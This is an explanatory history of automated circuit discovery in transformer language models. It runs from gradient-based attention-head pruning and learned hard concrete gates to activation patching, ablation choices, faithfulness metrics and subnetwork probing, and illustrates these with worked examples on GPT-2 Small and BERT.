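# The history of automated circuit discovery, from pruning attention heads to attributing edges

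## What a circuit is and what an automated search must do

Automated circuit discovery uses algorithms to find which parts of a neural network carry out a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. A language model does many things with one set of weights, so a researcher who wants to explain one of them, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, first has to locate the parts responsible. Until 2023, researchers did most of this searching by hand.

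In a model's computational graph, the nodes are the model's parts and the edges are the connections through which one part's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on a chosen task.

### The residual stream and the number of edges

Nearly all the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities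 for the next token.

Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, and later parts take their input from that sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update for one layer in two lines. With x for the stream as it enters the layer:

x′ = x + (the heads' outputs, computed from x)

x″ = x′ + (the MLP's output, computed from x′)

No part of the model overwrites x, so the input to any part is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Each part begins by multiplying this sum by a weight matrix, which is the same as multiplying each term separately and adding the results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to show that one can multiply the output weights of a part in layer 2 by the input weights of a part in layer 9 and get "virtual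 weights" that connect the two directly, regardless of the layers between them. (Each layer also rescales the stream before using it, which Elhage and colleagues set aside.) The computational graph therefore has an edge from every part to every part in later layers, not just the next one, and later methods rely on this.

This produces many edges. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the one this field usually tests on, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head takes three separate inputs from the stream. The query and key together determine which positions it reads from, and the value determines what it carries over. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 11, the possible sources below layer l are one embedding, 12l heads and l MLPs, for a total of 1 + 13l.

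- Head inputs: 12 heads times 3 inputs times (1 + 13l) sources, added up over the 12 layers, gives 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges.
- MLP inputs: an MLP also receives the 12 heads of its own layer, so it has 13 + 13l sources, and the 12 layers together give 13 × 78 = 1,014 edges.
- The output: the final logits draw on the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which gives 157 edges.

The total is 32,491 edges. Li and Janson (2024) reach the same figure in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* with a different grouping, in which 28,512 of the edges run from one head to another. Each edge in this count is only a possible connection. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applied a statistical test to those 28,512 head-to-head edges, and 1,051 passed, under four per cent. The pairs that passed were a median of five layers apart, compared with four for all eligible pairs, so the test found links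 between distant layers as well as nearby ones.

A search has to decide which edges belong in the circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the goal as a minimal subgraph for a given task and performance measure. Trying every subgraph is infeasible because there are 2^32,491 of them. They are also hard to rule out in bulk. Li and Janson point out that adding an edge can make a circuit worse, so when a circuit fails, the smaller circuits inside it may still work. Every method in this history therefore approximates the exhaustive search. It is also unclear whether the search has a single answer, since in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits that had different edges but did the same computation.

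### One prompt, two versions, two measures

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the example that recurs throughout this literature in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the model must predict the indirect object, which is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause.

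Finding what the model uses for this requires a second prompt that lacks the relevant information but otherwise resembles the original. For IOI, the usual corrupted version puts three unrelated names into the same sentence: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The next word should still be a name, but no name is repeated, so there is no reason to prefer one answer. Comparing the two runs picks out only the parts of the model that respond to that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other corruptions of the same sentence, each of which traces something different. For example, changing only the final "John" to "Mary" keeps the task intact but reverses the answer, so the comparison traces which name is the indirect object and its position in the sentence.

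Researchers also need a number for how well the model does the task. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small across 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". A part that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change the difference, which is usually what researchers want. Logits also suit the additive structure of the stream, because a part that adds 1 to a logit does so more or less regardless of what the other parts contribute. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

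The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full and altered models' probabilities for every possible next token. It is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all tokens, where P is the full model's probability and Q is the altered model's, and it is 0 when the outputs are identical. For example, the full model might give "Mary" 0.6, "John" 0.1 and everything else 0.3, while an altered model gives 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. The odds between the two names are still 6 to 1, so the logit difference is still 1.79. But the KL divergence is 0.25 (if the other tokens keep the same proportions), because the combined probability of the two names has fallen from 0.7 to 0.35. By choosing a measure, the researcher decides whether that loss counts as part of the behaviour under study.

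### Ablation

To learn whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its activation (the value it outputs on a given input) and see how the model's output changes. The replacement value can come from several sources. For example, a hypothetical head might output a single number, 5, on the clean prompt.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the head's average over some reference set of prompts, say 4.
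- Resample ablation takes its value on another prompt drawn at random from the task, say 7.
- Counterfactual ablation takes its value on the matched corrupted prompt, say 3. Many authors file this under resample ablation too.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses whichever constant does the least damage on average, say 4.4, found by gradient descent.

Setting a head's output to zero is usually a poor way to remove it, because later parts of the model may depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, replacing the output with its average over three-name prompts. This erases what varies between those prompts (which name it is) and keeps what is constant (that it is a name).

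Li and Janson give the clearest account of why the choice of replacement matters. Replacing an activation can hurt the model in two ways. It deletes information the model needed, which is the effect to be measured. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head that should have passed on "Mary" now passes on "Alice", and later parts of the model act on it. On IOI, for the median part, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 11.1 per cent as much as zeroing. Optimal ablation must do the least damage of any method whose replacement carries no information about the input, so only the size of the difference is informative. It suggests that the damage measured by the older methods was largely due to spoofing.

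Counterfactual ablation does fairly well by the same standard, since a prompt that shares nearly all its tokens with the original inserts little false information. But somebody has to write the matched prompt, and its tokens have to line up with the original's. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't line up, because the extra word shifts every later token by one place.

### Activation patching

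Activation patching applies the same idea to a pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with one activation overwritten by its stored clean value.

The effect is the share of the lost performance that the patch restores. It equals the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one, divided by the clean one minus the corrupted one. If the logit difference is 3.56 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 0.89 in the patched run, patching that head restores a quarter of the lost performance.

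One can also put a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the version in the list above denoising. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a part is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If two heads feed a third that needs both of them, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If the third head can work with either one, noising only one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the input it needs. A search that noises parts one at a time can therefore miss both heads of a redundant pair.

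Patching a head changes what every later part receives. To test a single edge, one changes the input of only one receiving part, by subtracting the sender's clean output from that input and adding the sender's corrupted output. This is possible because the stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts.

### Faithfulness

The standard check on a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and run the model on clean prompts. Faithfulness is how closely the ablated model reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56.

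A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, since the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80 per cent of the performance with 1 per cent of the parts than by one that recovers 90 per cent with 10 per cent. Measuring faithfulness as a percentage of the logit difference can also overstate how much of the model a circuit captures. Some heads push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may match or exceed the full model's score while missing much of what the model does. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

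*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the faithfulness score of the same circuit can change considerably with the details of the ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same discovery method had returned for the same task, and found cases where the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score.

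### Four choices

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, broke the manual work into three steps: pick a behaviour with a dataset and a measure, decide how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. They automated the last step. Anyone who builds or uses such a method has to settle four questions, and most of the disagreements in later sections are about one of them.

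The unit is what the search keeps or discards, such as a whole head, a single edge, a neuron, or a feature. A feature is a direction in activation space that is supposed to represent one concept, and *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) searches over features. Finer units take more computation to search. If each token position gets its own copy of the graph, as in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), GPT-2 Small has about 590,000 edges on IOI prompts instead of 32,491, and the larger Llama-3-8B has more than 25 million.

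The next choice is the replacement value, which can come from any of the kinds of ablation above. It determines what the circuit has to explain, because the circuit doesn't need to account for any information the replacement leaves intact. The output measure, usually logit difference or KL divergence, determines what counts as damage.

The methods differ most visibly in their search rule. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, removes edges one at a time and tests the model after each removal. Gradient methods estimate the effect of every edge at once, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025). A third approach uses gradient descent to train a mask, which assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic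 Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) collected thirteen algorithms in one library, eleven of which need a corrupted prompt for every clean one.

### Timeline

- 2019: Michel, Levy and Neubig score attention heads by their gradients in order to prune them. Voita and colleagues train on/off gates for the same purpose.
- 2021: Cao, Sanh and Rush learn masks over a model's parts, a method they call subnetwork probing. In December Elhage and colleagues publish their account of the residual stream.
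- 2022: Wang and colleagues trace the IOI circuit by hand.
- 2023: Nanda describes attribution patching, a gradient estimate of activation patching. Conmy and colleagues release ACDC in April, and later in the year Syed and colleagues apply the gradient estimate to edges (edge attribution patching, EAP).
- 2024: Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), average the gradients over several points to correct EAP's errors (EAP-IG). Kramár and colleagues propose other corrections (AtP\*), and Bhaskar and colleagues train masks over edges (Edge Pruning).
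- 2025: Mueller and colleagues publish MIB, a shared benchmark. Hanna and colleagues release circuit-tracer, software for tracing circuits through learned features.
- 2026: Makou and colleagues report in June that differently wired circuits can do the same computation. Seth and colleagues release their toolkit in July, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* follows in October.

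## Gradient scores for pruning attention heads

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. One way to choose what to delete is to remove each part in turn and measure the network's error, but that takes a separate pass through the data for every part. Derivatives can estimate all of those errors at once. Researchers worked out how in the late 1980s, about thirty years before anyone applied the idea to attention heads.

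### Derivatives as estimates of damage

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient α, where 1 leaves the unit alone and 0 removes it. They wanted to know how much the error E would rise if α went from 1 to 0. Instead of making the change, they took the slope of the error at α = 1 and assumed that it stayed the same all the way down:

E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α

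Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients during training, computes this slope for every unit at once, with α fixed at 1. Mozer and Smolensky also hoped to understand networks by trimming them to a simple rule. In one of their toy networks, a hidden unit for a rule that covered fifteen cases scored 1.49, and another for an exception that covered one case scored 0.17. They added that the same procedure could work on individual connections.

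A year later Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored single weights and used curvature in place of slope. A Taylor series approximates the change in error as the sum of a slope term, a curvature term and smaller terms. They dropped the slope term because a trained network is at a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero. They also assumed that the damage from deleting several weights equals the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. Each weight's score is then half the second derivative of the error times the square of the weight. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the predictions held for about the first 800 deletions. After that the error rose faster than predicted, partly because they had ignored interactions between weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives,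 including those for interactions, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, returned to using the gradient. They pruned feature maps, the separate output channels of a layer in an image network, and scored each one by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. In a trained network this gradient averages to about zero across examples, as Le Cun and colleagues had assumed, but it is not zero on each example, since a feature map may lower the loss on one image and raise it on the next. Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps these effects from canceling. If the products follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about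 0.8σ.

To check the estimate, Molchanov and colleagues removed the 4,224 feature maps of the image classifier VGG-16 one at a time and ranked them by how much the loss changed. Within single layers, the gradient score's rank correlation with this ranking averaged 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement). Across the whole network it was only 0.14, because the raw scores have different scales at different depths. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73. On another network, AlexNet trained on the ImageNet dataset, the gradient score reached only 0.55, while the second-derivative score reached 0.72.

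### A gate on every attention head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, brought the method to transformers. They multiplied the output of each head h by a gate ξ, normally 1, so that setting ξ to 0 ablates the head with zeros. The head importance score is the average absolute gradient of the loss L with respect to that gate, over examples x:

I = mean over x of |∂L/∂ξ|

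Raising the gate slightly adds a small multiple of the head's output vector a to the layer's output. The loss changes by the same multiple of a · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. The score is therefore

I = mean over x of |a · g|

which is the criterion of Molchanov and colleagues applied to heads. For example, a head that outputs (2, −1) where the gradient is (0.3, 0.1) has a product of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Extending the slope down to ξ = 0 gives an estimate that removing the head would lower the loss on this example by 0.5.

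Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. Without it, a head with products of 3 on one sentence and −3 on another would average zero, even though the model depends on the head both times. However, taking the absolute value means the score no longer shows whether a head helps or hurts the model.

They also adopted the per-layer normalisation, which makes the squared scores in each layer add up to the same total and so treats all layers as equally important. According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), researchers acknowledged in 2019 that this assumption fails for networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. A transformer's residual stream consists of such connections, so the assumption is doubtful for transformers too.

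Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass over the data, however many heads the model has. Testing the heads of a 144-head model one by one takes 145 forward passes, one for each head and one for the intact model.

### How many heads a model can lose

Michel and colleagues studied two models. One was an English-to-French translation model with an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. It has six layers of attention within the encoder, six within the decoder and six from the decoder to the encoder, with 16 heads in each layer. The other was BERT, a language model from Google with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on MultiNLI, a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

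Michel and colleagues began by ablating, or removing, one head at a time. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder changed translation quality significantly when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, from a baseline of 36.05. The other 88 heads may still contribute to translation. Michel and colleagues called them redundant given the rest of the model, and a head looks redundant in this test whenever another head can compensate for its removal.

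Next, Michel and colleagues cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. This did little harm in most layers, and in BERT it never changed accuracy significantly. But in the translation model, cutting the last layer of encoder-decoder attention lowered the score by at least 13.5 BLEU. These results are slightly optimistic, because they chose the best head on the same data they tested it on. When they chose it on separate data, cutting that layer lowered the score by 18.89 BLEU, and cutting any one of half the translation model's layers changed the score significantly.

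Heads were pruned across the whole model in order of importance score, a tenth of them at a time, starting with the lowest. Removing about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads or 40 per cent of BERT's caused no noticeable loss in performance, but removing more caused a sharp drop. BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews could lose up to 60 per cent of its heads without noticeable loss. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5 per cent faster on large batches.

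The score also gave a better pruning order than the measured effects of removing heads individually. This is odd because the score only estimates the effect of a removal, and Michel and colleagues don't explain it. An experiment by Molchanov and colleagues suggests one reason. Even with exact ablation results, they got higher accuracy by first pruning the parts whose removal changed the loss least in either direction than by first pruning those whose removal lowered it most. A part whose removal seems to help may still have a large effect on the network, and these effects accumulate over many removals. Ranking heads by the measured change in BLEU or accuracy means pruning such heads first, while the importance score takes an absolute value and so keeps them longer.

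Neither order accounts for how the importance of the remaining heads changes during pruning. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, showed that removing one head from BERT also changes the gradients in other layers, so a ranking made once goes out of date. They recompute a gradient score after every removal, which requires a new set of backward passes each time. With about a fifth of the heads left, their BERT model classified financial sentiment with 90.08 per cent accuracy, down from 96.82. They compared their method with random pruning and with a score based on how concentrated each head's attention is, but not with the 2019 score, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from recomputing.

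### Do the surviving heads explain anything?

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky tested whether a small set of heads that keeps most of a model's performance also explains how the model does the task, and found little evidence that it does.

They fine-tuned BERT on the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark, five times each with different random seeds, and extended the gates and scores to MLPs. Then they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of the heads and one MLP, recomputed the scores, and repeated this for as long as the model kept over 90 per cent of its full performance. If the remaining components held the knowledge needed for the task, roughly the same heads should remain in all five runs. Agreement between the runs was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most heads had similarly low scores,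 so the order in which they were removed was close to arbitrary. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, since each seed produces a slightly different one.

The importance of a head also depended on which other parts of the model remained. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, 22 per cent of the heads remained, compared with 49 per cent when they pruned MLPs as well. They infer that a model with fewer MLPs has to rely more on its heads.

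They then reset the subnetworks to BERT's pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again. Random subnetworks of the same size mostly did as well as the selected ones. Even subnetworks built from the discarded parts, with randomly chosen parts added to reach the same size, averaged 0.67 across the tasks, close to the 0.68 of a strong pre-BERT system. Two things weaken this evidence against the explanatory reading. Retraining shows what a set of parts can learn, which may differ from what those parts were doing in the original model. The subnetworks were also mostly over half the size of the full model, so a random one would share many parts with the selected one.

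For a more direct test, Prasanna and colleagues looked at the heads that survived in all five runs. They sorted attention patterns into types. Some were too simple to carry much linguistic information, such as always attending to the previous word or to punctuation, while the rest might carry some. Surviving every run had almost no correlation with having one of these richer patterns (0.015, or 0.025 after adjusting for the size of the vectors that a head reads). The sorting was crude, and they allow that the information could lie in combinations of heads. But Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, likewise concluded that knowing a head's role is little help in predicting whether it can be pruned.

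Part of the trouble may be how these studies define importance. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) contrasts scores computed with all other heads held fixed, as in Michel and colleagues' work, with the learned gates of Voita and colleagues. With learned gates, the other heads adapt during pruning, and the remaining heads tend to have recognisable functions. However, the adapted heads may no longer correspond to those of the original model.

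### Gradients averaged along a path

The slope at ξ = 1 also gives little information about how the loss changes at smaller values of ξ. Suppose the loss hardly changes as a head's contribution falls to half, then rises steeply as it falls to zero. The head gets a low score because the slope at ξ = 1 is near zero, even though removing the head greatly increases the loss.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, dealt with this by using a technique called integrated gradients. They scaled a layer's attention weights (how much each token attends to each other token) from zero to their normal values in 20 steps, computed the gradient of the model's output at each step, and averaged the gradients. Multiplying each weight's average gradient by its normal value gives a score for every pair of tokens in every head. A head's importance is its highest pair score, averaged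 over examples.

When only 10 per cent of BERT's heads were left, accuracy on MultiNLI was about 60 per cent with Hao and colleagues' ranking and about 40 per cent with a single-gradient score like that of Michel and colleagues. Hao and colleagues describe the two methods as competitive overall. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging gradients, because Hao and colleagues' score also uses the highest token pair rather than a sum over pairs, and the probability of the right answer rather than the loss.

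Hao and colleagues' pair scores come closer to an explanation than a list of heads does. They joined the strongest pairs across layers into a tree that traces how information from the input words reaches the prediction. They also took words from the highest-scoring pairs and inserted them into other inputs. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy on one class of MultiNLI examples from 82.87 to 0.8 per cent, so the model does rely on something the scores identified. But the nodes of these trees are words, and the scores add up all the heads in a layer, so a tree doesn't show which heads carried the information.

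### Why this was compression and not yet explanation

The head importance score was designed to make models smaller, and several choices that suit pruning make it less useful for explaining a behaviour. For example, zero ablation removes a head's entire output, including any constant offset that later parts of the model depend on, so a head can score highly without passing on any information about the input.

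The tasks were also very broad. Translating a sentence draws on vocabulary, grammar, word order and much else, and a head that matters for any of these can get a high average score, so the score gives little information about the head's role. In the indirect object task, by contrast, the two prompts differ only in the information under study. Michel and colleagues also left all the MLPs in place, so much of each pruned model was untested.

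Conmy and colleagues removed some of these obstacles in 2023 by adapting the score as a baseline for ACDC. They replaced the loss with a measure of the chosen task, scored MLPs and the query, key and value of each head separately, and made the gate interpolate between the clean activation a and the corrupted activation a′. The score for one prompt pair is then |(a − a′) · g|, so any constant offset cancels. Apart from the absolute value, this is essentially the formula for attribution patching. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes getting a circuit from the scores by keeping the k highest-ranked parts.

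Pruning heads still produces a list of parts with no account of how they connect. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) points out that this method can remove edges only by removing whole heads. If a head in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small and another in layer 9 both remain, all three edges between them (to the later head's query, key and value) also remain, even if the model uses only one.

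## Learned gates, from head pruning to subnetwork probing

The head importance score leaves every gate at 1 and uses the slope there to estimate the effect of closing the gate. A second approach from 2019 trains the gates, so that gradient descent closes the ones the model doesn't need. Each gate reaches its final value while many others are closed, so training accounts for some interactions that a one-off ranking misses. However, gradient descent works by small adjustments, which can't be made to a gate that is only on or off.

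### Making an on/off gate trainable

Suppose each part of a network has a gate that is either 0 or 1. A natural quantity to minimise is

loss with the gates applied + λ × (number of open gates)

where λ is the price of keeping a part. The number of open gates, which researchers call the L0 norm, has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a gate flips and then jumps by 1. Penalising the sum of the gates' sizes (the L1 norm) would give a gradient, but it would also shrink the gates that stay open and so weaken parts that the model needs.

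Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, made each gate random and trained its probability of being open. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, so it changes smoothly as they change. The loss also has to change smoothly, and the existing methods for this had drawbacks. The straight-through estimator rounds each gate to 0 or 1 and ignores the rounding when computing gradients, which biases them. Sampling gates from the concrete distribution, a smooth approximation to a coin flip, never gives exactly 0, so no part of the network is ever fully removed.

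Louizos and colleagues stretched the concrete distribution slightly past 0 and 1 and cut off the excess. They named the result the hard concrete distribution. Each gate has one trainable number, log α, and drawing a value for the gate takes four steps:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + log α) / β), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).
3. Stretch s from the interval (0, 1) to (γ, ζ) = (−0.1, 1.1), which gives 1.2s − 0.1.
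4. Clamp the result: anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

The constant β controls how strongly the values bunch near the two ends, and Louizos and colleagues set it to 2/3. The probability that a gate is not exactly 0 then has a simple formula:

P(open) = sigmoid(log α − β ln(−γ/ζ)) ≈ sigmoid(log α + 1.6)

The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all gates.

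For a gate with log α = 0, three draws might go like this:

| u | s | 1.2s − 0.1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

This gate is exactly 0 in about 17 per cent of draws, exactly 1 in another 17 per cent, and somewhere between in the rest. It counts as 0.83 of an open gate in the penalty. If training lowers log α to −3, the gate is 0 in 80 per cent of draws and counts as 0.20. After training, the gate is no longer random and takes the fixed value 1.2 × sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, clamped as before. Before clamping, this value is −0.04 for log α = −3, so the gate stays closed, and 1.04 for log α = 3, so the gate stays fully open.

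The penalty always pushes log α down, while the loss pushes it up if the part is useful. If the gate only took the values 0 and 1, training would keep the part whenever removing it raised the loss by more than λ. Training needs the intermediate values because the loss gives a gate no gradient when its sampled value is clamped. With them, training also accounts for a rise in the loss at low gate values, which the head importance score misses.

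Louizos and colleagues wanted smaller and faster networks, so they trained the weights and the gates together. Whether the weights could change mattered a great deal later, when researchers began using gates to explain networks.

### Which heads a translation model keeps

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put hard concrete gates on attention heads. Before pruning anything, they looked at what the heads did in models that translate English into Russian, German or French. The encoder of each model had six layers of eight heads. To find the important ones, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's top output score and divides it backwards among the neurons that contributed to it. Among the high-ranking heads they identified three roles:

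- A positional head puts its largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position, either the previous or the next token, at least 90 per cent of the time.
- A syntactic head links words in a particular grammatical relation. It has to do so at least 10 per cent more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance for that relation. In an English–Russian model, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 for the rule. For getting from a noun to its adjective, the best head scored 74 per cent and the rule 72, so that head did not qualify.
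- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent token in the sentence. Each model had one in its first layer. In the model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest token in 66 per cent of the sentences tested.

They then added a gate to each encoder head of a trained model and continued training. They updated the encoder's weights but kept the decoder's fixed, so that the decoder could not learn to take over the functions of the pruned heads. Larger values of λ left fewer heads. Nearly all gates ended up either open or closed, although the penalty does not reward a gate for being fully open.

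On WMT, a standard collection of translation data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the English–Russian model's score by 0.15 BLEU. On subtitles, where sentences average 8 tokens instead of 24, a model with only four encoder heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The specialised heads were the last to be removed, and all their roles were still present when the subtitles model had 17 heads left.

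Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder. Removing all but 58 heads lowered the score from 29.6 to 29.36 BLEU. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20 per cent of their translation model's heads before quality suffered. They used a different model, but much of the gap is probably because they did not retrain it.

Retraining also makes the result harder to interpret. When few heads remained, roles moved between them, and some positional heads also began to track syntax. The relevance ranking was computed on the model before pruning and also favours specialised heads, which supports the conclusion that the original model relied on them. However, Voita and colleagues looked for roles mainly among the high-ranking heads, so they could easily have missed a less important head with an unfamiliar role.

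Other researchers used the same gates purely for compression. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019), in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, gated small components of each weight matrix and trained the weights alongside. They found that one value of λ could produce models of very different sizes after a slight change in the learning rate. They therefore replaced the fixed price with a target size t. If s is the expected size, their penalty is

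λ₁(s − t) + λ₂(s − t)²

and training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ until the model reaches the target. Removing half the parameters of a 100-million-parameter language model raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 24.5 to 25.3. Control over size is useful in circuit discovery too, where fair comparisons need circuits of equal size.

### Subnetwork probing

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used learned gates to find out what information a model already contains. The usual method was probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as each word's part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the activations presumably contain that information, but a classifier with enough parameters can learn the task by itself, in which case its success reveals little about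 the model.

Cao and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained a hard concrete mask, which sets some of the weights to zero, and a task head, the final layer that turns BERT's output into labels. By default each gate covered all the weights of one neuron. They kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant.

They compared this subnetwork probe with an MLP probe, a classifier with one hidden layer on top of the frozen model, and with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. As a control, they ran all three methods on BERT with its encoder layers reset to random values, and again with the word embeddings reset too. A good probe should score high on the pretrained model and low on the reset ones.

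| Task | Network | Subnetwork probe | MLP probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | Pretrained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | All reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entities | Pretrained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | All reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |
| Part of speech | Pretrained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
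| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | All reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |

The fine-tuning column shows why frozen weights matter for explaining a model. On dependency parsing, the task of finding grammatical links between words, a BERT with random weights reached 74.48 after fine-tuning, nearly as high as the MLP probe's score on the pretrained model. If the weights can change, a high score may reflect what the network learned during the test. A mask over frozen weights can only remove weights, so the remaining computation uses weights that were already there.

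The subnetwork probe scored about 10 points higher than the MLP probe at parsing on the pretrained model, but the two scored about the same when the encoder was reset to random weights. The subnetwork probe's advantage therefore depended on what the model had learned in pretraining.

The part-of-speech result is weaker. The subnetwork probe scored 93.39 on the pretrained model and 87.53 with a random encoder, so pretraining the encoder accounts for only about 6 points. Cao and colleagues explain that the reset encoder still receives BERT's word embeddings, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech. The probe also scored slightly higher than the MLP probe on both random networks. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, which probably lets the task head learn the usual tag of many common words.

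Cao and colleagues also compared the probes by the number of bits needed to store their parameters. A mask with one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices takes 72 bits and still did well at parsing and part-of-speech tagging, whereas the MLP probe's accuracy dropped steeply at about 20,000 bits. These counts exclude the task head, which both methods train. The head can evidently learn a good deal, since parsing scores on random networks were around 40 or higher.

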